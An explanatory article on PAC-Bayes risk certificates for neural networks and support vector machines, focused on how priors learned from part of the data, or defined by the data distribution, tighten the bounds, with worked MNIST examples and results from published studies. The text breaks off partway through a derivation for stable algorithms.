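# Data-dependent priors in PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

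## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and why does the prior matter?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a result from statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a predictor's error rate on new data, using its performance on the data at hand. It applies to randomized predictors and holds with a probability the user sets in advance. For a neural network, the bound depends mostly on how far the trained distribution over the network's weights is from a reference distribution, called the prior. In the basic theory, the prior is fixed before any data arrive. A data-dependent prior uses some of the training examples, and the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks on standard image benchmarks rely on one.

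### Risk and empirical risk

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output by way of a long list of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, which leaves open how it will do on examples outside that set. Learning theory assumes that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The *risk* of a network with weights $w$ is its expected loss on a fresh example $Z$ from that distribution:

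$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w, Z)].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because the distribution is unknown. The observable counterpart is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$\hat L_S(w) = \frac{\ell(w, Z_1) + \dots + \ell(w, Z_n)}{n}.$$

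For a network fixed before the sample is drawn, the risk and the empirical risk are close. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for losses between 0 and 1, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is about 0.012. This argument doesn't apply to a trained network's empirical risk on its training examples, because training fits the weights to those examples.

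One way around the problem is to require the inequality to hold for every candidate predictor at once. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works this out for a finite set of $M$ predictors. The chance that at least one of the $M$ inequalities fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, and this "union bound" changes $\log(1/\delta)$ into $\log(M/\delta)$. The extra $\log M$ is there because we have to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best. Bounds of this type are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

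A network has a continuum of possible weights, so $M$ is infinite. The classical substitute for $\log M$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a family of predictors can produce. For neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so bounds based on it require about as many examples as weights before they drop below an error rate of 1. A bound that is no better than a trivial one, such as an error rate of 1, is called *vacuous*. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 hidden units in the first layer are already enough to make VC bounds vacuous.

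### Random weights, prior and posterior

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single weight vector with a probability distribution $Q$ over weight vectors. The *randomised predictor* belonging to $Q$ draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction it makes. Its risk $L(Q)$ and empirical risk $\hat L_S(Q)$ are the averages of $L(w)$ and $\hat L_S(w)$ over those draws. The distribution $Q$ that comes out of training is the *posterior*, and the *prior* $Q^0$ is the reference distribution to which the theory compares it. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

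$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) = \int \log\left(\frac{dQ}{dQ^0}\right) dQ,$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $Q$ puts its mass where $Q^0$ has little. In a PAC-Bayes bound this *KL term* takes over the job of $\log M$. The finite case shows why. If the prior is uniform over $M$ predictors and the posterior sits on one of them, the divergence is exactly $\log M$. If the posterior spreads evenly over $k$ of them, it is only $\log(M/k)$. So a large group of good predictors is cheaper to single out than a lone one, and the same holds for a large region of good weights in a network.

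The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics and can mislead. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses belief about the parameters before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to give the posterior. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior need not express anyone's belief, and the posterior may be any distribution. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) stress in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that no likelihood factor connects the two, so it makes no sense to ask whether a trained posterior approximates "the true posterior". A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Germain and colleagues (2016) showed in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that, in the special case where the loss is the negative log-likelihood, minimising a PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximising the Bayesian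 marginal likelihood, and the best posterior is then the Bayesian one.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Most certificates for neural networks come from one inequality, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced in 2001 and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, brought into its present form. Take a loss between 0 and 1, a sample of at least 8 examples, and a prior $Q^0$ that does not depend on the sample. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, simultaneously for all distributions $Q$,

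$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) + \log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

On the left stands the *binary kl*, the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $q$ and $p$ of heads:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

The bound limits how far the risk can lie from the empirical risk. Its right-hand side has two parts, both divided by $n$. The KL term depends on the result of training. The logarithm accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample and is small. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$, it is about 9.9, or 0.00016 after the division. The bound is usable because it holds simultaneously for all $Q$, so the user can choose the posterior after seeing the data, by any method, including minimising the bound itself.

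Maurer introduced the $2\sqrt n$ in the bound. Earlier versions had $\log(2n/\delta)$ in the numerator and $n-1$ in the denominator. He called the gain "not spectacular". His version gives the same limit with a failure probability smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, a 1 in 100 chance of failure becomes less than 1 in 10,000.

His short proof shows where the prior comes in. For any fixed $w$, the expectation of $\exp\{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))\}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. This limit still holds after averaging over weights from the prior, because the averages over weights and samples can be exchanged. By convexity, moving from the prior to any other distribution $Q$ adds at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)$ in the exponent. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, completes the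 proof. Only the exchange of averages requires the prior to be independent of the sample. This exchange would fail if the prior had been fitted to the same examples, so any method for learning a prior from data has to deal with this problem.

### From the bound to a certificate

The theorem limits a divergence, whereas the user wants a number for the risk. Write $c$ for the right-hand side. With the empirical risk $q$ held fixed, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ is zero at $p = q$ and climbs steadily as $p$ rises above $q$. The largest $p$ that still satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \le c$ is therefore an upper limit on the risk, and this number is the *risk certificate*:

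$$L(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q\,|\,c) = \sup\{p \in [0,1] : \mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \le c\}.$$

The inverse has no simple formula in general, but a computer can approximate it quickly. Dziugaite and Roy used five steps of Newton's method. When the empirical risk is zero, the inverse is exactly $1 - e^{-c}$, which is close to $c$ for small $c$.

A cruder route gives a closed formula. Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. Substituting this into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives $2(L(Q) - \hat L_S(Q))^2 \le c$, and solving for the risk yields

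$$L(Q) \le \hat L_S(Q) + \sqrt{c/2},$$

where $c$ is still the KL term plus the logarithm, divided by $n$. This is the square-root bound that David McAllester published in 1999, with Maurer's improved logarithm. It is easy to differentiate, hence its use in training objectives, but it is wasteful for accurate predictors. With zero empirical risk and $c = 0.01$, inversion gives a certificate of 0.010 and the square root gives 0.071.

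The empirical risk of a randomised network is an average over infinitely many weight vectors, so in practice no one can evaluate it exactly. The usual remedy is to draw many weight vectors, measure their average error on the sample, and apply a first kl inversion to get an upper limit on the empirical risk. This limit then replaces the empirical risk in the bound. The extra step has a small probability of failure, which adds to $\delta$.

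### Why the KL term becomes large

Almost all of this work uses Gaussian distributions with independent weights, because their divergence has a simple form. Suppose weight $i$ has mean $\mu_i^0$ and variance $b_i^0$ under the prior, and mean $\mu_i$ and variance $b_i$ under the posterior. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) = \frac12\sum_i \left( \frac{(\mu_i-\mu_i^0)^2}{b_i^0} + \frac{b_i}{b_i^0} - 1 + \log\frac{b_i^0}{b_i}\right).$$

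The first fraction is the squared distance training moved the weight, in units of the prior's variance. The remaining terms sum to zero when the prior and posterior variances are equal, and to a positive number otherwise.

The KL divergence is a sum over weights, so small movements add up. A weight whose mean moves one prior standard deviation from its starting value, with its variance unchanged, contributes one half. A million such weights contribute 500,000. With 60,000 examples, the right-hand side of the bound is then above 8, which makes the bound vacuous whatever the training error. If every weight moves a tenth as far, the total is 100 times smaller, at 5,000, and the right-hand side falls to about 0.08.

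Widening the prior shrinks the distance term, but the variance terms grow unless the posterior widens too. A posterior standard deviation one tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8 per weight to the KL divergence, even if the mean has not moved. Widening the posterior adds noise to the weights, and too much noise ruins the predictions. A useful certificate therefore needs a posterior that is close to the prior, tolerant of noise and accurate.

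A *data-free prior* is fixed before any training data are seen, which limits the choice of centre. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring the prior at the random initial weights works much better than the obvious choice of zero. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its predictions, so every good solution has many copies scattered through the weight space. A random start breaks this symmetry, and training tends to end at a copy near the initial weights.

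### First bounds for neural networks

Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, were the first to apply PAC-Bayes bounds to neural networks. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 examples of an artificial problem and 200 examples of ADULT, a public data set. After training, they randomised each network by adding Gaussian noise to its weights. They raised the noise variance for each weight until the training accuracy fell by a set amount, then rescaled all the variances together so that the total loss in accuracy was 5 percentage points on the artificial problem and 1 on ADULT. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude below the best available bounds for ordinary networks. However, they apply to the noisy network and not the one that was trained, as the "(Not)" in the title indicates.

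The weight-by-weight search does not work for large networks, where changing a single weight often has no visible effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy used optimisation instead. They first trained a network by stochastic gradient descent, then used gradient descent on a relaxed form of the PAC-Bayes bound to adjust the means and variances of a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. They hypothesised that gradient descent finds good solutions only where they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good. If so, the posterior can be broad and its KL term moderate.

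The task was a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. The prior was centred on the random starting weights, with the same variance for every weight. They chose this variance from a fixed grid after seeing the data, and used a union bound to account for the choice. Each certificate holds with probability 0.965. The table gives some of their 2017 results, along with the randomised network's error on 10,000 test images.

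| Network in Dziugaite and Roy | Weights | KL term | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| 2 hidden layers of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| 3 hidden layers of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 |
| 2 hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| 1 hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 0.503 |

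These were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They grow slowly with the size of the network. Between the first row and the fourth, the number of weights increases fivefold and the certificate rises by 0.06. In the last row the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, but the network could still memorise nearly all of them. This moved the weights far from their starting point and made the KL term about 40 times that of the same network on true labels, so the KL term separates learning from memorising. The certificates are poor estimates of the error rate, however, because they are five to six times the test error.

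In the largest network, the KL term averages 0.0036 per weight. A weight that kept its prior variance would reach that figure by moving less than a tenth of a prior standard deviation, which is roughly all the movement the bound allows in a network of that size.

### A certificate worked through

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained certificates on the full ten-class MNIST task. For one of them, they used a fully connected network with 600 units in each hidden layer and a data-free prior, a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. They trained the posterior on all 60,000 training images by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. The posterior's empirical error was 0.0951, and the KL term divided by $n$ was 0.1383, so the KL term was about 8,300.

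With $\delta = 0.025$ the logarithm adds 0.00016, so $c$ is about 0.1385. The task is then to find the $p$ above 0.0951 at which $\mathrm{kl}(0.0951\|p)$ reaches 0.1385. At $p = 0.3155$ the two parts of the binary kl are

$$0.0951\,\log\frac{0.0951}{0.3155} \approx -0.114 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9049\,\log\frac{0.9049}{0.6845} \approx 0.253,$$

and their sum is 0.1385, up to rounding. The certificate is 0.3155. (The authors estimated the empirical error from 150,000 draws of the weights. As 0.0951 leads straight to the published certificate, it seems to include the margin for that step already.) McAllester's form would have given 0.358. On the 10,000 test images the randomised predictor had an error rate of 0.0921, less than a third of what the certificate allows.

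Nearly all of the gap comes from the KL term. If the KL term were zero and the empirical error stayed the same, the certificate would be about 0.10. For the certificate to reach 0.15, the KL term would have to fall to about 790, less than a tenth of its actual value.

The data-free prior also made the predictor less accurate. An ordinary network of the same architecture, trained without regard to a bound, had a test error of 0.0152. The starting weights had an error of 0.8792, about the same as guessing, and minimising the bound kept the posterior too close to them to become accurate. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gave the KL term less weight in the objective, the randomised predictor's test error fell to 0.0293. However, the KL term rose to about 41,000 and the certificate to 0.5516, so this prior did not allow both a fairly accurate predictor and a fairly tight certificate.

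Better optimisation has changed little since. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived sharper training objectives and tried them on a similar MNIST network with a data-free prior. After tuning, all three objectives they compared gave a certificate of 0.315. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best certificate was 0.738, from a four-layer network with fewer than 10,000 weights. For larger networks, the optimisation left the posterior equal to the prior, with a KL term of zero and a vacuous certificate. They attributed this to a penalty that grows with the total number of weights, even when only a few directions in weight space matter for the task.

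### What a good prior has to do

The prior limits how tight a certificate can be, however well the posterior is optimised. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for a broad class of PAC-Bayes bounds including the one above, the best certificate any posterior can reach depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. The shape of the weight space and the architecture of the network matter only through that distribution. A tight certificate is possible only if the prior gives enough probability to predictors with low risk.

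A prior's average error is a poor guide to how tight the bound will be. In one example with 500 data points, one predictor is perfect on the data and another is wrong half the time. A prior that gives each a probability of one half has an average error of 0.25, yet a standard PAC-Bayes bound gives an error certificate of 0.062. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with an error of 0.1 has a lower average error but gives a worse certificate, 0.155, because the posterior cannot shift to a better predictor.

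The probability that the prior needs to give good networks can be very small. If a set of good networks has probability $p$ under the prior, restricting the prior to that set gives a posterior with a KL term of $\log(1/p)$. In the MNIST example, a KL term of 790 corresponds to $p = e^{-790}$. With a Gaussian prior centred on random initial weights, the posteriors that training has found so far have KL terms larger than 790. Centring the prior on weights that already classify well would greatly increase $p$, and the natural way to find such weights is to train on part of the data and keep the rest for the bound.

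## How can a prior be learned from data without breaking the bound?

If the same examples are used to learn the prior and to compute the certificate, the certificate can be badly wrong. Suppose 55,000 training images are each labelled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. Every network then has a risk of exactly 0.5 on new images labelled the same way. Now suppose a large network memorises the training labels, and both the prior and the posterior are centred on its weights, with the same noise, small enough that the randomised predictor makes no training errors. The empirical risk is zero, and so is the KL term, because the prior and posterior are identical. With $\delta = 0.025$, the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is $9.84/55{,}000$, which gives an error certificate of 0.00018 when the true risk is 0.5.

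Almost any draw of the labels would give the same result, because the data-dependent prior invalidates a step in Maurer's proof. That step exchanges the average over samples with the average over networks drawn from the prior, which is justified when the prior is chosen independently of the sample. The average of $\exp\{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))\}$ is then at most $2\sqrt n$, here about 469. A network chosen in advance fits all 55,000 coin-toss labels with probability $2^{-55{,}000}$. When it does, the exponential equals $2^{55{,}000}$, since $\mathrm{kl}(0\|0.5) = \log 2$, so perfect fits contribute only 1 to the average. If the prior is instead concentrated on a network that fits the sample, a perfect fit is certain and the average is $2^{55{,}000}$.

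The same mistake is harder to notice with real labels. Centring the prior on a fully trained network makes the certificate little more than the training error, whether or not the network has overfitted.

### Splitting the sample

The simplest remedy is to divide the $n$ examples into a *prior set* of $m$ examples and a *certificate set* $S_{\text{cert}}$ of the other $n-m$. Any method may turn the prior set into a prior $Q^0_{\text{pri}}$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the whole sample, simultaneously for all distributions $Q$,

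$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_{S_{\text{cert}}}(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{pri}}) + \log\frac{2\sqrt{n-m}}{\delta}}{n-m}.$$

The proof needs only the standard theorem. Hold the prior set at some particular value. The examples are independent, so the certificate set is still a sample of $n-m$ independent draws from the data distribution. The prior is now one fixed distribution that does not depend on those draws, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound fails with conditional probability at most $\delta$. This is true for every value of the prior set, so averaging over those values gives

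$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{prior set})\big] \le \delta.$$

The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) states a version of this theorem for decision problems with rewards and traces the technique to Matthias Seeger's work on Gaussian processes.

The proof allows any training method for the prior, including early stopping and heuristics that nobody can analyse. It does not allow the certificate set to influence the prior indirectly. Someone who tries many splits and reports the smallest certificate has used the certificate set to choose the prior, and so has someone who tunes the prior's learning rate that way. A union bound can pay for a limited amount of such selection: choosing among $J$ priors adds $\log J$ to the numerator. (Other bounds let the prior depend on the full sample, at the price of a different extra term.)

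### Training the posterior on all the data

Unlike the prior, the posterior can be trained on the prior set and the certificate set together, because the inequality holds for every $Q$ at once. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2007), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, conceded that this might look like "cheating" but pointed out that only the prior has to be independent of the examples on which the bound is evaluated. An ordinary test set can't also be used for training, because the usual confidence limit applies only to a predictor chosen without it.

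The empirical risk in the bound must still be an average over the certificate set alone. If it also included examples from the prior set, a prior that had memorised those examples would lower the empirical risk without raising the KL term.

The coin-toss example shows how the split bound prevents false certificates. Let the prior memorise half of the images and keep the other 27,500 for the certificate. If the posterior stays at the prior, it gets about half of the certificate images wrong, and the certificate correctly comes out near 0.5. If further training makes the posterior memorise the certificate images as well, the empirical risk is zero but the true risk is still 0.5. The theorem then implies, with probability 0.975, that

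$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{pri}}) \ge 27{,}500 \log 2 - 9.5 \approx 19{,}050.$$

Memorising each random label costs about $\log 2$, or one bit, in the KL term.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues built their self-certified networks by training the prior on one part of the data and the posterior on all of it, then computing the certificate on the part not used to train the prior.

### A smaller KL term against fewer examples

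A split replaces the KL term in the numerator of the bound with one that should be smaller, and the $n$ in the denominator with $n-m$. For the same posterior, and leaving aside the small logarithms, the split gives a tighter bound when

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{pri}})}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)} < 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

With a half-and-half split, the learned prior has to cut the KL term by more than half.

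The MNIST certificate of 0.3155 worked through earlier has a KL term of about 8,300. Suppose half of the 60,000 examples are used to learn the prior and the empirical error stays the same. If the learned prior is useless and the KL term remains at 8,300, the right-hand side doubles to 0.277 and the certificate rises to 0.43. The certificate stays at 0.3155 if the KL term falls to about 4,140. If the KL term falls to 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.034 and the certificate is about 0.19.

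*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compared data-free and learned priors on MNIST, using small networks with 100 units per hidden layer. The learned prior gave a much tighter certificate. The data-free prior gave 0.321, while a prior learned from half of the training data gave 0.030, with a KL term below 1. Training the posterior added very little accuracy, reducing the test error from 0.031 for the randomised prior to 0.027.

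Once the KL term is this small, the number of certificate examples becomes the main limit on the certificate. For an empirical error of 0.05 and a KL term of exactly zero, the certificate is 0.056 with 30,000 certificate examples and 0.063 with 6,000. Giving more data to the prior therefore helps only while it still improves the predictor or reduces a KL term large enough to affect the certificate. The best split in practice varies with the data set.

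### Learned priors for support vector machines

Ambroladze and colleagues worked with support vector machines (SVMs), where the trade-off is easy to see geometrically. An SVM maps an input $x$ to a list of features $\phi(x)$ and predicts one of two classes from the sign of $w\cdot\phi(x)$. Training chooses the weight vector $w$ to separate the classes with a wide margin.

To get a randomised predictor, they scaled the trained vector $w$ to length 1 and used a Gaussian posterior centred on $\mu w$, with variance 1 in every direction. The length of a weight vector does not affect its predictions, so a larger $\mu$ simply makes the noise matter less. A data-free prior of the same shape, centred on zero, gives a KL term of $\mu^2/2$. For a learned prior, they trained another SVM on the prior set, scaled its weight vector $w_{\text{pri}}$ to length 1, and centred the prior on $\eta w_{\text{pri}}$.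 The KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{pri}}) = \tfrac12\|\mu w - \eta w_{\text{pri}}\|^2.$$

If $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, the best choice of $\eta$ is $\mu\cos\theta$, which makes the KL term $\tfrac12\mu^2\sin^2\theta$. At a given $\mu$, splitting the data in half tightens the bound if $\sin^2\theta$ is below one half. This requires the weight vector of the SVM trained on half of the data to be within 45 degrees of the final one.

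Because $\eta$ is part of the prior, it cannot be chosen freely after seeing the certificate set, as the posterior's $\mu$ can. Ambroladze and colleagues fixed a list of $J$ lengths in advance and added $\log J$ to the bound's numerator to account for picking the best. Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, later derived the same term by using an equal mixture of $J$ Gaussians as a single prior. The mixture's density is at least $1/J$ times that of any component, so its KL term exceeds that of the nearest component by at most $\log J$, which is about 2.3 for ten lengths.

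The 2007 experiments used four public data sets of 569 to 7,400 examples, with 80% of each for training, and averaged over 50 random divisions. When half of the training data went to the prior and ten lengths were on offer, the average certificate fell on every data set:

- from 0.334 to 0.306 on breast cancer diagnosis
- from 0.254 to 0.184 on image segmentation
- from 0.198 to 0.151 on Waveform, an artificial problem
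- from 0.212 to 0.109 on Ringnorm, also artificial

With a single length, the same split made all four certificates worse, and Ringnorm's was 0.265. The lengths ran from 1 to 100, so the single length was presumably 1, which would explain the failure. If $\mu$ is 20, a prior centred on zero has a KL term of 200. A prior of length 1 in exactly the right direction only reduces that to 180, while the split halves the number of examples. Ambroladze and colleagues concluded that the prior's direction matters more than its length. That seems right once the list contains a suitable length, since 100 or 500 lengths did no better overall than ten.

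Ambroladze and colleagues chose the SVM's settings by minimising the bound over a grid of 225 combinations. Each combination produces its own prior, so a strict certificate needs a further $\log 225 \approx 5.4$ in the numerator, which their formulas omit. With half of the data in the certificate set, this adds 0.024 to the right-hand side for breast cancer, where the gain was smallest, and at most 0.006 for the other datasets. The certificates apply to the randomised predictor, and the guarantee for the ordinary SVM is twice as large. For Ringnorm, that guarantee is 0.218, and the selected classifier's test error was 0.026.

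### Training towards the prior

Parrado-Hernández and colleagues introduced the *prior SVM*, which, unlike an ordinary SVM, takes the prior's location into account during training. A standard SVM penalises $\|w\|^2$, the squared distance of the weights from zero, as well as examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. The prior SVM replaces the first penalty with $\|w - \eta w_{\text{pri}}\|^2$, so it fits the remaining examples while staying as close to the prior as it can. Methods that train a network by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound balance fit against distance from the prior in much the same way.

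They also proposed an *expectation prior*, which needs no prior set. It is centred on a multiple of $w_p = \mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class. If the classes are equally common, this is half the difference between the average features of the two. The true $w_p$ depends on the data distribution but not on the sample, so a prior centred there is valid. Nobody knows $w_p$, but the sample average $\hat w_p$ is close to it with high probability. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, adding

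$$\eta\,\frac{R}{\sqrt n}\left(2 + \sqrt{2\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

to the distance between $\mu w$ and $\eta\hat w_p$ covers the estimation error. The denominator of the bound remains $n$.

The table gives their 2012 averages on five two-class problems. The learned priors used half of the training data, and each bound used $\delta = 0.01$.

| Data set | SVM, data-free prior | SVM, learned prior | SVM, expectation prior | Prior SVM, learned prior | Prior SVM, test error |
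|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.148 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Waveform | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.246 |
| Ringnorm | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.194 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Spam | 0.230 | 0.171 | 0.221 | 0.137 | 0.082 |

For the ordinary SVM, the learned prior helped on four of the five problems but hurt on Pima, which has only 768 examples. That leaves about 300 for the certificate, probably too few for the learned prior to make up for the lost examples. On the larger sets, certificates with a learned prior fell faster as the training set grew than those with a data-free prior, despite the smaller denominator. Training towards the prior improved the certificates further on every problem, and letting the prior and the posterior use different penalties for errors reduced the spam certificate again, to 0.113.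 The prior SVM's test errors were close to those of an SVM tuned by cross-validation, except on spam, where the cross-validated SVM did better, with an error of 0.067.

The expectation prior gave the tightest certificates for the ordinary SVM on Waveform and Pima, but almost no improvement on Ringnorm and spam. It can help only to the extent that the difference between the class averages points in the right direction.

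In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested neural networks on what appears to be the same spam data. A data-free prior gave a certificate of 0.485, and a prior learned from half of the training data gave 0.127. The second certificate is about the same as those of the 2012 SVMs, but the network's data-free certificate was much worse than theirs, so learning the prior improved its certificate far more.

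### Priors defined by the unknown distribution

The expectation prior uses a freedom that the theorem has always allowed. The prior must be independent of the sample, but it may depend on the data distribution in any way. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, asked which fixed prior is best on average. Write $\bar Q$ for the posterior averaged over all possible samples. Then for any fixed prior $Q^0$,

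$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\bar Q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|Q^0).$$

The last term is zero when the prior is $\bar Q$. The expected KL term then equals the mutual information between the sample and the weights drawn from the posterior, which measures how strongly the weights depend on the sample. No fixed prior can have a lower expected KL term. For algorithms whose output depends little on any single example, a Gaussian centred on the average learned weights is a practical approximation to $\bar Q$.

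$\bar Q$ is unknown, so Catoni replaced it with a *Gibbs distribution*. Start from a spread-out distribution $\pi$ over weights and favour those with low risk:

$$G_\beta(w) \propto \pi(w)\,e^{-\beta L(w)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is just $\pi$, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the best predictors. The risk $L$ is unknown too, but there is an observable counterpart $\hat G_\beta$, with the empirical risk in its place. Catoni showed that, on average over samples, swapping $G_\beta$ for $\hat G_\beta$ in the KL term costs at most $\beta$ times the gap between risk and empirical risk. That gap is what the bound is meant to limit, so it can move to the other side of the inequality. For $0 < \beta < n/2$ the result is

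$$\mathbb{E}[L(Q)] \le \frac{1}{1-2\beta/n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat L_S(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat G_\beta)}{\beta}\right].$$

If the posterior is $\hat G_\beta$ itself, the KL term is zero even though the reference distribution came from the full sample. This is consistent with the coin-toss example because the factor in front limits how closely $\hat G_\beta$ can fit the training data. With $\beta = n/10$ the factor is 1.25. The risk on coin-toss labels is 0.5, so the average training error of $\hat G_\beta$ must be at least $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$, which rules out memorisation. Catoni also derived versions that hold with high probability. He cautioned that the refined bounds have looser constants, and advised trying the simplest bounds first on complex data.

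Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, and again in a longer paper of 2013, developed the idea for a matched pair, with $Q^0 = G_\tau$ as the prior and $Q = \hat G_\tau$ as the posterior. Adding the KL divergences in both directions cancels the unknown normalising constants:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) + \mathrm{KL}(Q^0\|Q) = \tau\big[L(Q) - \hat L_S(Q)\big] + \tau\big[\hat L_S(Q^0) - L(Q^0)\big].$$

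Both brackets are gaps between risk and empirical risk, which the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound can limit. This leaves a quadratic inequality for the KL term. As *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* sets out, its solution for a loss between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) \le \frac{\tau^2}{2n} + \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known before any data arrive. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$, the limit is about 410 at $\tau = 6{,}000$ and about 31,000 at $\tau = 60{,}000$. At the larger $\tau$, even a posterior with no training errors would get a certificate of about 0.40.

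Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, found a serious weakness in this result, which is that for a given $\tau$ the limit on the KL term is the same for real labels as for random ones. If $\tau$ is large enough for the posterior to memorise random labels, this limit must be large for the bound to hold on them, so the bound is also loose for real labels. In their experiments, networks sampled at high $\tau$ overfit random labels but generalised well on real data, so the bound was vacuous on real data even though the actual generalisation gap was small.

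A prior learned on a held-out part of the data avoids this problem because its KL term is computed from the actual weights. It works with any training method, while the result of Lever and colleagues requires a Gibbs posterior, which is very hard to sample exactly for a neural network. The drawback is a smaller certificate set, but the split might be worthwhile even for someone who knew the data distribution. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020) describes a case in which the best fixed prior gives a vacuous bound because training on different samples produces very different weights. Letting the prior depend on the early training examples removes much of that variation and makes the bound non-vacuous.

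## Can a prior be centred on what the algorithm learns on average?

A Gaussian centred on an algorithm's average learned weights can approximate the best fixed prior. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a bound that a user can evaluate. Nobody can compute the centre of this prior, because it is an average over samples from an unknown distribution, but the bound only requires a limit on how far the trained weights are likely to fall from it. Such a limit exists for any algorithm whose output changes little when one training example changes. All $n$ examples remain available for the certificate.

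Write $A(S)$ for the weights that training produces from the sample $S$, and $\bar w = \mathbb{E}[A(S)]$ for their average over samples of size $n$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on $\bar w$ and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on $A(S)$, both with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The centre $\bar w$ depends on the algorithm and the data distribution but not on the sample, so the standard PAC-Bayes bound applies. Since the variances are equal, only the distance term of the KL divergence remains:

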